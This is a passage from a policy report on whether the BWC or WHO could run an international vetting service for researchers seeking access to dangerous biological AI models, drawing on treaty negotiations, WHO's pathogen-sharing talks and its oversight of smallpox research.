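Article III forbids States Parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone, or to help any state, group or international organization acquire them. Article X commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes, and gives them the right to take part in it. It also requires them to avoid hampering economic or technological development when they apply the treaty.

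The articles do not conflict on paper, because one covers weapons and the other peaceful work, but the same materials and knowledge serve both. The treaty addresses this with the general purpose criterion, which prohibits everything relevant unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A model that designs viral proteins would help with a vaccine or a weapon in much the same way, so the decision to share it depends on what the user intends.

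Both sides can cite past Review Conferences. Six of them noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the treaty. Three of those six also called for effective national export controls, so that governments authorise transfers only for uses the treaty does not prohibit. The chair's draft recalls both statements.

In August, India and Norway tried to turn this history into text that everyone could accept. One line, on keeping national transfer rules consistent with the treaty's "objectives and provisions", came from earlier Review Conferences. Russia wanted to drop "objectives and provisions". The United States agreed, and in the same speech proposed adding that national controls on transfers are important to prevent proliferation. Belarus asked who would decide what such measures covered. China said it wanted the original line to refer only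 to Article X because of the American proposal, then offered "particularly" Article X as a compromise. Iran wanted to mention export control regimes. Uganda pointed out that transfers also matter in an emergency response under Article VII, and Tunisia noted that Article III also applies to transfers.

The next day India described two groups in the small negotiating room, with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. They had reached a provisional understanding on what the cooperation mechanism would discuss, but in the plenary they disagreed over whether the mechanism "may", "should" or "will" report on the state of cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will". Delegations agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers after the facilitators rewrote it to recall earlier Review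 Conferences, but they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open.

The wording affects who has to justify a refusal. Exporting states argue that Article III binds each of them individually. If an American company helps a weapons programme, the United States cannot excuse itself by pointing to approval from an international body in Geneva. Its licensing officials may also have intelligence that they cannot show to the buyer. If they approve the wrong download of a model's weights, they cannot get the weights back, and the treaty has no inspectors who could check the buyer's purpose afterwards.

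Importing states also have a strong argument, because they gave up biological weapons under a treaty that promised them access to peaceful biology. An exporter that refuses a licence without giving reasons may be protecting the public, its own industry or its foreign policy, and the buyer cannot tell which. Many importing states also face frequent outbreaks and have few laboratories, so a mistaken refusal may harm them more than it would a rich country.

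The exporters' case is convincing for the small number of tools that would seriously help a weapons programme. It is much weaker for routine tools, and it does not justify refusing applicants without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. A vetting scheme could concede a good deal to importing states on procedure without lowering the standard for the most dangerous models.

### A refused credential as a denied transfer

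If the host refuses the Paraguayan virologist and her government complains under Article X, the government would first have to show that the exchange the article protects includes model access. It seems to have an arguable case, because a model's answer is scientific information in the ordinary sense and downloaded weights look like technology.

A government contesting a refusal would also have to show that a State Party was responsible. This is difficult now because OpenAI and Anthropic have not signed the treaty and may turn customers away for commercial reasons. If a BWC office refused a researcher under criteria that States Parties had written, her government could hold those states responsible. Moving vetting to the BWC would therefore make refusals easier to contest. A government might welcome that, but the BWC would face disputes that companies can mostly avoid.

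The host could reply that Article X covers only peaceful purposes and that it applies the article by checking each applicant's purpose. It could add that vetting increases exchange, since without it developers would offer their strongest models to fewer people. This is a good answer if the applicant failed because she could not explain her project, but a weak one if she failed because her university has no biosafety committee, since that shows only that the university lacks money.

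Even the meaning of "peaceful" could cause disputes. On 20 August Cuba asked to replace "purposes not prohibited" with "peaceful purposes" in one line of the text. Meyer resisted at first, saying that what was peaceful for him might not be peaceful for someone else. The delegates adopted the Cuban wording a few minutes later because Article X already uses it. They could leave the term undefined, but a reviewer assessing the virologist's file would have to decide whether the research was peaceful.

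States Parties would have to consult one another about the complaint, as Article V directs, because no court would settle it. The August text would make the cooperation mechanism a place to discuss obstacles to exchange, and Paraguay could raise a refused credential there year after year. It could not force the host to reverse its decision, but it could withhold its agreement on another matter until the host did.

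### The American controls of June 2026

The strongest evidence that a credential would have limits is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to cut off all users. The government acted over software vulnerabilities and later lifted the ban, but until then people who used the models for biology also lost access.

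An international credential would have made no difference to the virologist that day, because Anthropic has to obey American law and the credential would not have counted as an American export licence. The same might apply to a Paraguayan colleague working in Boston, because American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

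A credential that recorded verified nationality could have helped Anthropic comply more narrowly, by blocking only non-Americans. American users would have benefited, but a supposedly neutral record would have made it easier to exclude foreign researchers. If the host left nationality off the credential, developers could not use it this way, but they would have to check nationality themselves.

States could agree by treaty to honour one another's credentials. The United States would have to join, change its own rules to match and refrain from using any national security exception, all of which seems unlikely so soon after the June order. In the meantime, a credential can only show that someone has passed the host's checks. The developer would still have to check whether its own country's law allows it to serve that person, and the host should tell applicants this plainly before they submit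 their passports.

### Three cases that would test the host

If the host proposed stricter checks for a new class of models that can plan experiments with viruses, a single government could block them under consensus because its universities cannot produce the required grant records. The old criteria would stay in force, and the new models would either fall outside the scheme or get weaker checks than they need. Developers would probably add their own rules to fill the gap, so researchers would need a credential and a separate approval from each company, which is the duplication the scheme was meant to end. States Parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on the general principles once and leaving the list of models to experts. A government that objected could demand a review within, say, 30 days, but the new list would apply in the meantime.

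In the second case, an applicant works at a military institute and her government vouches that her research is defensive, but the host suspects otherwise. The treaty permits defensive research, and military laboratories in many countries do it, so her workplace is weak evidence either way. If the host rejects the assurance, it comes close to accusing a State Party of breaking the treaty, which a support office has neither the mandate nor the evidence to do. If it always accepts such assurances, a government with a secret weapons programme can obtain credentials for the people running it.

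Delegates had a milder version of this argument on 18 August, when they discussed whether scientific advisers should declare conflicts of interest. Russia said nomination by a State Party was the best guarantee, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block experts. Cuba doubted that anyone could verify the declarations. France wanted experts to submit their declarations before appointment so that governments could check them. The United Kingdom suggested a review of any member who had filed a false declaration. Italy thought the damage to a state's reputation would be a significant safeguard.

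Reputation offers little protection here, though it may restrain a government that is choosing an adviser. A government with a secret weapons programme is already risking far more than embarrassment. The host should treat a state's word as one piece of evidence and ask every applicant from a military institute, including American ones, for evidence their government does not control, such as published work or a collaborator abroad. For the most dangerous models, it could also limit these applicants to API access, where the developer can see what they do. A determined state could still fake much of this evidence, so developers should keep the right to refuse someone who holds a valid credential.

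In the third case, a state calls a refusal a sanction. In BWC debates, "unilateral coercive measures" refers mainly to economic and trade sanctions. CBW Events called these measures probably the hardest issue of the August session. Suppose the host turns down an Iranian biochemist and Iran says the host is enforcing American policy. If the host applied published criteria and found that her stated project did not exist, the accusation would be false, but the host could not prove this in public without revealing her file. If the host refused her because her employer was on an American exclusion list, the accusation would have some merit.

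The host could protect itself by separating its own refusals from those required by national law. It might tell the biochemist that she had passed vetting but that the developer's government did not allow the developer to serve her. Iran could then direct its complaint at Washington. The host should also publish refusal rates by country and by reason, and let an independent reviewer read disputed files in confidence. A hostile government would dismiss these measures, but others could judge the host's decisions without relying only on its word.

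### Whether consensus would apply to individual applications

If the BWC hosted the scheme, States Parties would legally need consensus only to create it. They could then delegate decisions to trained staff, who could approve or refuse applicants every day without asking any government. No sensible proposal would put 20,000 applications a year before 189 governments.

Governments would still have to agree by consensus, at regular intervals, on the budget and the number of posts, and perhaps on changes to the criteria. In the October 2025 draft, both planned mechanisms also need the Review Conference to renew their mandates. If vetting had the same rule, a government angry about refusals could end the scheme by withholding its agreement, and every credential would lapse.

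In February, some delegates wanted the mechanisms to lapse unless each Review Conference renewed them, while others wanted them to continue until a conference decided to stop them. The second rule is much safer for vetting because one state could not close the scheme by blocking its renewal. However, one state could keep a bad scheme running by blocking its closure. An independent review every few years, with the power to suspend staff or criteria, would limit the damage.

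The founding decision would therefore have to delegate decisions on individual cases, let experts update the criteria, provide lasting funding and continue by default. Each of these provisions takes away power that governments have spent four years defending, in some cases even against panels that can only give advice. Governments might agree more readily to a scheme without these provisions, but it could stop working the first time it refused a researcher whose government objected. Anyone assessing a proposal to host the scheme under the BWC should check early what happens when its mandate runs out.

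## The World Health Organization: powers, money and membership

WHO can make decisions that some of its members oppose, which in practice the BWC cannot. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, could probably create a vetting service by a simple majority vote, at a cost that would be very small relative to its budget. But the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, left WHO in January 2026. The remaining members still disagree about whether people who download virus sequences should have to give their names.

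### Which vote could create a vetting service

Every member has one vote in the Assembly, which meets each May. WHO's *Constitution* (1946) lets it issue recommendations on any health matter, but members may ignore them. WHO can also adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them within a set period, and conventions, which are treaties that bind only the members that accept them.

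Regulations bind member governments that don't opt out, but the Constitution allows them on only five subjects: preventing the international spread of disease, naming diseases and causes of death, standards for diagnosis, the quality of medicines and similar products in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those products. An AI model is not a medicine, so a vetting scheme would have to count as a way of preventing the spread of disease. Supporters could argue that keeping a dangerous model from a bioterrorist does that. This would be a very broad reading of a clause about quarantine, and a government that disliked the result could opt out, as the United States did with the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, WHO's main rules on outbreaks.

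A resolution backed by contracts would be simpler. The Assembly would ask the Director-General to set up the service, and WHO would sign agreements with developers and researchers. WHO already does something similar for influenza under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the Assembly adopted in 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but WHO uses it to sign binding contracts with vaccine makers and others that receive flu viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories together owe about $28 million a year, and for over a decade WHO has taken such payments under rules written by states.

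| Route | Majority needed | Who must comply | Possible use in vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution and contracts | Simple | Developers and researchers who sign | Creating and running the service |
| Regulation | Simple | Members that do not opt out | Making governments require user checks |
| Convention | Two-thirds | Members that accept it | Making governments share background information |
| Budget decision | Two-thirds | All members, through their dues | Paying staff |

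These majorities count only members who are present and vote for or against. If 180 members voted, 91 could create the service but 120 would have to approve the budget. A formal agreement with another intergovernmental organization, for instance to search its records, would also need a two-thirds majority.

Members rarely use this power, but it prevents a single objector from blocking a decision, as one could under BWC rules. When Slovakia demanded a vote on the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

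A majority vote in the Assembly still can't make a reluctant government cooperate. Most delegates come from health ministries, which do not control police records or security files. The Assembly could request that information by resolution, but only a convention could oblige a government to supply it, and a government with something to hide would not join.

### A large budget with little room in it

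WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. Vetting 20,000 researchers would cost roughly €5 million a year, by the earlier estimate, or about 0.3% of WHO's budget per year. WHO also has lawyers, a procurement department and offices in some 150 countries, which the BWC's support unit would have to build or borrow.

However, much of WHO's money is already committed to particular programmes. In 2020–21, donors earmarked nearly nine-tenths of their voluntary contributions, and the Director-General cannot spend a polio grant on vetting researchers. Members have since agreed to raise their assessed contributions, including by 20% for 2026–27, which gives WHO more money it can allocate itself. Vetting would have to compete for this money with programmes that have just lost staff.

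WHO told members in November 2025 that its workforce would shrink by almost a quarter by mid-2026, from about 9,400 posts in January 2025. Few health ministers would want to defend hiring reviewers for American software companies while WHO dismissed tuberculosis specialists. Fees from developers would address that objection, and the influenza contracts show that members can accept such fees.

Campaign groups told the Director-General in an open letter, *Urgent Concerns Regarding WHO Pathogen-Sharing Practices and the PABS Annex Negotiations*, that WHO's secretariat had repeatedly rejected proposals to run its own database of pathogen sequences. According to the letter, the secretariat cited a lack of resources and the risk of disrupting existing databases, but never gave members an assessment of either. The groups want the database, so their account is partisan. Still, if the secretariat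 does not want to run a database, it would probably be at least as reluctant to hold researchers' passport scans and decide who is suspicious.

### What the American withdrawal changes

The United States says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the deal. It had been WHO's largest donor, and it left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too, and its government now considers itself outside WHO. WHO's Constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to withdraw when it joined in 1948. Argentina did not, so its legal position is less clear.

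OpenAI and Anthropic could still sign contracts with WHO, because a company can do business with an international organization that its government does not belong to. But a contract would not protect them from an American order like the one of June 2026. The US government could also tell them informally not to let an organization it has just left decide who uses their products, and a developer that depends on federal contracts and export licences would probably comply.

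WHO would have trouble vetting Americans as well. Many applicants would work at American universities, and WHO would have no member government to ask about an unfamiliar institution or a doubtful affiliation. It could rely on public records and the universities themselves, and these would be enough for most applicants. For the most dangerous models, where a security record might matter, WHO would have to either give American applicants a weaker check than applicants from cooperating countries or turn them away.

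The members might not want to serve them anyway. In the current talks on sharing pathogens, described below, governments disagree about whether laboratories in countries outside the Pandemic Agreement may receive material. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026) write in *WHO*, a report for the campaigning organization Third World Network, that the EU saw no problem, since WHO contracts would govern the sharing. Some other members opposed letting such laboratories receive samples or become WHO reference laboratories. A government that thinks Americans should not get its viruses while the US stays outside the agreement may also object to their getting a credential that its dues help pay for.

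WHO's distance from the US government makes it more credible as a neutral host, since Iran or Cuba could hardly accuse it of carrying out American policy.

### Guidance on dual-use research

Dual-use research is work done for good reasons that someone could use to cause harm, such as an experiment that shows how a virus evades a vaccine. WHO has advised governments on it for years. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) asks governments to assess the risks of such research, decide which ministry is responsible, and pass laws or set up oversight where they are missing. It also advises universities, funders, publishers and scientists. The framework is not binding, and WHO does not use it to review particular projects or researchers.

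An advisory group of outside experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, helps WHO carry out this work. Like the planned BWC science panel, the group could advise on which biological AI models need strict checks. One advantage over that panel is that the Director-General can appoint experts and ask them a question without every government's consent. But the group has no authority over researchers.

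WHO's laboratory biosecurity guidance, updated in 2024, comes closer to dealing with individuals because it covers theft and misuse of dangerous samples. It addresses who may enter a laboratory and whether staff are reliable, but leaves those checks to employers and national authorities. It also recommends written agreements when laboratories send samples elsewhere. The campaigners' letter quotes the guidance's suggested terms, which include the quantity of material, limits on its use or distribution, and liability for any harm. A licence for downloading a model's weights could cover much the same points, apart from quantity, which means little for a file that anyone can copy.

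WHO's most prominent guidance on AI concerns health care. In 2024 it published advice on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other data, and it revised that advice in 2025. The advice is mainly for governments, developers and health services, and covers issues such as wrong answers, bias and patients' privacy. The 2022 framework is a better basis for vetting criteria because it already covers deliberate misuse. According to the campaigners' letter, the framework also warns that large biological datasets could be misused and calls for mechanisms to keep them secure.

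### Should users of virus sequences have to register?

WHO's members are now negotiating something much closer to vetting. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 provides for a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The details are left to an annex, which the Assembly must adopt before countries can sign the agreement.

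Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, quotes one of the co-chairs as saying there was significant progress. Three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the goal of finishing in time for the Assembly in May 2027. The right to vote has not made these talks quick, because an annex would be of little use if the main vaccine-producing countries or the main sources of new pathogens had voted against it.

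For vetting, the most important difference between existing sequence databases is whether users must identify themselves. GISAID, which many laboratories used to share coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept an agreement. The three large public databases that make up the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) do not, so anyone can use them anonymously, as Third World Network explains. One of the three, GenBank, belongs to the US government, and WHO has no power to make it change this policy.

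The negotiators' draft of March 2026, the IGWG Bureau's *WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System*, would require little of users. A database recognized by WHO would have to tell them the terms, including that they may use the sequences only for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, and warn them that they could lose access if they broke the rules. It would not have to register them or check their identity. Under the draft, any state can complain about a laboratory or database to the Director-General, who may suspend or withdraw WHO's recognition. The draft has no procedure for complaints about individual users, and no appeal for someone who loses access.

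By July delegates had moved somewhat. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a set of slides summarizing two weeks of informal talks, records openness to "click-wrap" agreements, which a user accepts by ticking a box. Registration "remains contentious". Some delegations considered it essential for accountability and for verifying identity, while others called it a barrier to research and to moving data between databases. One question in the slides is whether different kinds of user could face different requirements. Carter and Butchello's risk levels also vary the requirements, but by tool rather than by user. Delegates also worried that companies would call themselves non-commercial to avoid their obligations. A vetting service would have the same problem with any category that applicants choose for themselves.

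Governments are split in nearly the opposite way from the BWC talks. Developing countries, which fear losing control of their pathogens, want users to identify themselves. The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland are among those opposed, according to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes two competing models. Under the Africa Group's model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would be bound to terms early. The EU would link existing databases, each with its own way of granting access. China and India belong to the Group for Equity, which also wants users to register, but in the BWC talks China resisted American wording that favoured national transfer controls.

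This is probably because governments want to know who uses the things they supply. Developing countries expect to supply many of the pathogens, and American companies supply the AI models. Support for identity checks on pathogen data is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would vote on identity checks for models. It could even weaken their case against checks for models, since they have spent a year arguing that asking scientists for their names does not obstruct science.

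By Third World Network's account, the opponents' technical argument has not fared well. Several databases briefed delegates on 7 and 8 July at the request of the countries opposed to registration, and one delegate told Third World Network that nothing in the briefings made registration impractical. The INSDC databases objected that members were asking them to act as police. All the databases except GISAID proposed searching patents, regulatory filings and publications for the identifying codes attached to sequences, then conceded that this would be difficult. Third World Network campaigns for registration and does not name its delegates, but GISAID's existence supports their view that registration is practical. AI companies would have even less reason to call registration impractical, since they already require it.

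Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, has a better argument against tying access to conditions. He works for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, and he supports sharing the benefits. But he argues that conditions on access slow down honest researchers and give WHO little leverage, because a user who dislikes the terms can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. He would instead enforce the obligations when a manufacturer asks to sell its product, because governments have real power at that point.

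The objection is less serious for a model such as Mythos 5.2, which has no exact substitute elsewhere. Love's alternative would not work for biosecurity, because someone making a weapon will never seek a regulator's approval, as a vaccine maker eventually must.

Most of the registration proposals serve benefit-sharing rather than security. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a paper from an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, objects that countries would have to share pathogens while users could choose whether to join the system. A register that answers this objection needs to show who used a sequence and whether they owe anything, but not whether they are dangerous. The Paraguayan virologist could register with a passport and a university address, and so could a colleague who intended to cause harm.

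Some scientists do want the register for security. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a group of scientists and campaigners asked members to require verified identities, logs of who opens which data, and reports of hazardous research and laboratory accidents. They argued that someone can rebuild a virus from its published sequence using synthetic DNA, and that AI tools make it easier to design new ones. Their proposals would not involve judging a person's purpose or searching her background. They would cover only the second of the seven vetting tasks, though the records might help an investigator after an attack.

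In the slides, WHO's secretariat also warned delegates that "legally binding" could mean consequences within WHO's own rules rather than an obligation that a national court would enforce. That would be a serious weakness in a contract that promises vaccines during a pandemic. It matters less for a credential, because WHO can revoke one without going to court, although the revocation only has an effect if the developers act on it.

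### What approving medicines does and does not show

WHO already runs an approval service that companies pay for. Under its prequalification programme, a manufacturer applies to have a vaccine, medicine or diagnostic test assessed for quality, safety and efficacy. Experts, many of them from national regulators, study the manufacturer's data, and inspectors visit the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list that UNICEF and other large buyers rely on. Manufacturers pay to apply and to stay on the list, although donors also support the programme.

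The programme shows that WHO can publish technical standards, hire specialists, and charge companies fees but still refuse them. It can also withdraw approval. Covaxin, an Indian coronavirus vaccine, had passed a related procedure for emergencies, but in April 2022 WHO suspended its supply through United Nations buyers after inspectors found problems at the factory. The manufacturer was an important supplier in a large member state, so WHO would face a roughly similar situation if it had to withdraw an influential university's credentials.

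Manufacturers accept the inspections required to get on the list because buyers such as UNICEF will not otherwise order their vaccines. For vetting to work the same way, developers would have to refuse to serve people without a credential, at least for their most dangerous models. If each company also kept its own route to access, applicants whom WHO refused would use that instead, and the most doubtful applicants would be the first to do so.

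The comparison fails because no test measures what a virologist intends, whereas inspectors in different countries can test a batch of vaccine and get much the same result. Her papers show that she is competent, but competence makes her more useful to a weapons programme as well as to a vaccine project. WHO can publish its reasons for suspending a factory, which has no right to privacy, but publishing its suspicions about a researcher could end her career. The speed and volume of the work also differ, since assessing a medicine takes months and the programme handles far fewer applications than the thousands that researchers might send each year.

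WHO would be better suited to approving institutions than individual researchers. It could inspect a university's biosafety committee, how it confirms who works there and its record of handling complaints, much as it inspects a factory. Developers could then trust that university to vouch for its own staff, as Feldman and colleagues propose. The Paraguayan virologist would benefit more than someone at Harvard, because few AI companies would ever visit her campus. Universities that failed at first would need help to qualify, or approval would mostly go to the richest.

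### Would security screening harm outbreak reporting?

The International Health Regulations require governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. WHO cannot punish a government that fails to report, and one that reports promptly may suffer travel bans and lost trade. WHO therefore depends on health officials to respond to its inquiries, and these are often the same small group of virologists who would apply for AI access. If WHO had just refused some of them as security risks, the others might be slower to help.

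Governments have withheld help before. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The influenza framework that settled the dispute took four years to negotiate. Suspicion of spying can do even more damage. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and militants later cited it when they attacked polio workers. WHO's polio programme suffered even though WHO had no part in the CIA's operation.

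WHO can often detect an outbreak without a government's trust, but it needs that trust to investigate. On 31 December 2019, its office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. WHO then needed Chinese officials to provide samples, patient data and access to the city.

Governments already bargain over what they share. Ramakrishnan (2026, in *WHO*) reports that in the September 2026 talks, many developed countries wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others refused because scientists might find such a virus in a remote animal population, where it posed no immediate risk to people. One delegate from a developing country said governments like theirs could not accept a duty to share pathogens while richer countries rejected access contracts and early benefits. Vetting would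 add another grievance to these talks, but it could also count as a benefit if it gave developing countries' scientists better access to AI.

The same governments want WHO's databases to verify identities, so they evidently do not think an identity check would ruin their relations with the organization. A health minister can accept that WHO refused an applicant because her university did not confirm her post, but he will find it much harder to accept that WHO considers his country's leading virologist dangerous and cannot tell him why, especially if he suspects that the secret information came from a rival's intelligence service. The objection is therefore convincing against security screening by WHO, but weak against WHO setting criteria, confirming affiliations or inspecting universities.

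The Assembly could try to protect outbreak work by putting vetting in a separate agency. In 1965 it created one for cancer research, the International Agency for Research on Cancer in Lyon, which has its own governing council and budget. A vetting agency on that model could keep its files away from WHO's outbreak staff, and its council could include only the countries willing to pay. But an angry health minister might not distinguish between the agency and WHO. The cancer agency admits only WHO members, so under the same rule the United States would still have no seat.

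## How the World Health Organization oversees smallpox research

WHO already decides whether each proposed research project using live smallpox virus may go ahead. Approved projects must take place in one of two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. According to *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* (Inglesby, 2018), no other pathogen is under such strict international control.

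### Eradication and the two repositories

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A WHO vaccination campaign wiped it out in nature in 1977, and countries then stopped vaccinating, so almost nobody is immune today. Many laboratories still had samples, and in 1979 a WHO commission recommended that no more than four keep the virus and the rest destroy their stocks or hand them over. Most countries complied. By 1984 only two collections remained, with about 300 samples at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and about 120 at an institute in Moscow. This history comes from *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science* (Tucker and Okutani, 2004), a paper for an international commission on weapons of mass destruction.

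In 1994 Russia secretly moved its smallpox collection to VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia, and told WHO afterwards. The move broke WHO's rules, but WHO could do nothing about it, and VECTOR is now the official Russian repository.

The World Health Assembly had planned for both countries to destroy their stocks in June 1999. But a defector had revealed that the Soviet Union once produced smallpox as a weapon, and the US government wanted time to develop better defences in case other countries had hidden supplies. The Assembly's 1999 resolution let the two laboratories keep the virus until the end of 2002, provided that all research took place "only with the agreement and under the control of WHO". In 2002, after the anthrax letters in the United States, the Assembly dropped the deadline. It again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, according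 to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, told Tucker and Okutani that the US government saw the review process as a way to put off destruction indefinitely. He may have been right, but the research has also produced treatments. The US regulator approved the first drug to treat smallpox in July 2018, and a second had been approved by late 2021.

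### How a project gets approved

A scientist at CDC or VECTOR usually writes the proposal. Outsiders can also apply if they are willing to work in one of the two laboratories. Teams from the US Army and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory have done so at CDC in Atlanta. Applicants send the proposal to WHO before they ask a government for funding.

Five practising specialists in the virus family that includes smallpox then comment on the application. The first five came from the CDC, VECTOR and institutions in France, Britain and Belgium. Riccardo Wittek, the Swiss virologist who set up the process, would ask the applicants about anything unclear and write a consensus report with recommendations.

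The reviewers look at scientific merit, biosafety and whether the project fits WHO's agreed research programme, which mainly covers tests, drugs and vaccines. They also expect the project to have a defined end. Early on, the committee turned down a broad drug development programme because it could not finish before the 2002 deadline. The committee also allowed less basic research, partly because much of it could use harmless fragments of DNA instead of live virus. Carter and Butchello would have developers ask much the same question at their highest risk level.

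The five specialists belong to the larger Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the scientific name for the smallpox virus). The committee began with ten advisers and 16 voting members, who came from all of WHO's regions. It meets about once a year, hears from the researchers and makes recommendations. WHO's secretariat gives final approval. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the committee assessed ten continuing projects in 2018 and the secretariat approved them.

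WHO designed the specialist review to be quick, though Tucker and Okutani don't say how many days or weeks it takes. But a disputed proposal can take years. In December 2001, the committee asked for a risk analysis of an American plan to add a marker gene to the virus, which would have sped up drug testing. In November 2003, its technical advisers supported the plan, but the committee referred the question to two more WHO groups.

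Afterwards, researchers report their progress at the annual meeting. The committee reports to the Director-General, who reports to the Assembly, and WHO publishes the meeting reports online. The report on the 2021 meeting gives the approval status of each proposal and summarizes the approved projects, so a government or campaign group can see what the two laboratories are doing.

Very few proposals fail. By 2004 the committee had sent back only one for revision, the marker-gene plan. According to WHO, in 2013–14 the specialists approved only extensions of existing projects and had not approved the one new proposal they received. In 2021 the committee recommended continuing the earlier projects and approved one amendment. The low failure rate is hard to interpret because nearly all applicants come from two institutions that know what the committee will accept.

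Both institutions also have a permanent representative on the committee. According to WHO, the committee's chair works for the British defence laboratory whose scientists have used the virus in Atlanta. Members serve as individuals and declare their interests. In 2021, five members other than the repositories' representatives declared that they worked for government agencies. In such a small field, it would be difficult to find reviewers who understand the work and have no connection to it.

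The process has cost WHO little. In its first years, Switzerland donated $250,000 for the annual meetings and paid part of Wittek's salary so he could spend a quarter of his time on it. WHO had no full-time employee supporting the committee, and Tucker and Okutani concluded that it handled some policy questions poorly as a result.

### When governments disagree with the experts

The marker-gene plan failed for political reasons. The committee came to support it, along with a proposal to put single smallpox genes into related viruses. But a debate in the World Health Assembly overturned the committee's approval, according to a Third World Network briefing in the archive of the People's Health Movement, a campaign group that wants the virus destroyed. According to the briefing, the debate also led to a better regional balance on the committee and more openness about its work. WHO's current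 rules prohibit any genetic engineering of the smallpox virus.

The campaigners see this as correcting lax oversight, but it also meant that governments overruled specialists who had judged an experiment safe. An Assembly that can overrule specialists on projects could also overrule them on a researcher's credential.

The committee can withhold approval from new work, but it cannot force a government to destroy viruses it already holds. In 2002 it agreed unanimously that CDC should destroy some old hybrids of smallpox and animal viruses, which the committee thought had no further scientific use. The US government refused, partly because it expected pressure to destroy another part of the collection every year. David Heymann, a senior WHO official, told Tucker and Okutani, "We have no mechanism for enforcing our recommendations".

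### Inspecting the two repositories

In 2007 the Assembly told WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO sends independent experts from several countries, usually for about a week. In 2019 it used the same team for both sites. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that the visits normally follow the annual maintenance shutdown, when inspectors can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus.

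The inspectors read documents, examine the building and talk to staff. In 2019 they used a European standard covering 16 aspects of laboratory safety and security. After the inspection, WHO asks the laboratory for an action plan. It asked CDC to provide one within 30 days (WHO, 2017). The laboratory remains responsible for the virus. WHO publishes each report after removing sensitive details, but this can be slow. The report on the May 2022 visit has a reference number from 2024.

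| CDC, Atlanta | VECTOR, Siberia |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | November–December 2009 |
| May 2012 | October 2012 |
| May 2015 | December 2014 |
| May 2017 | October 2016 |
| May 2019 | January–February 2019 |
| May 2022 | October 2023 |
| May 2024 | November 2025 |
| April–May 2026 | |

VECTOR went four years and eight months without an inspection, more than twice the intended interval. This was partly because of COVID-19, which led WHO in November 2021 to reschedule VECTOR's inspection for that December and CDC's for the following May. The CDC inspection took place on time, but VECTOR's was 22 months late. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably contributed to the delay, although WHO's published list gives no reason.

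Inspections have resumed despite the war, and WHO's team visited CDC in spring 2026 even though the United States considered itself to have left WHO in January. WHO (2026) reported no problems that needed immediate correction. The United States and Russia evidently still value the visits, probably because a clean report from foreign experts reduces suspicions about what they do with the virus.

WHO's inspectors visit only the sites where governments have declared that they keep the virus. In June 2014, 16 old vials turned up in another American facility, and six contained live smallpox virus. No inspection had found the vials, though a WHO team and a committee member later watched them being destroyed. Tucker and Okutani mention suspicions that Russia kept undeclared stocks at a military site. WHO's inspectors have no mandate to look for such stocks.

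### Rules on viral DNA

WHO lets laboratories outside the two repositories study pieces of the virus's DNA because the pieces are not infectious. These laboratories must ask for the material and may not pass it on. None of them may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, its complete set of DNA. WHO also forbids attempts to produce live virus from DNA.

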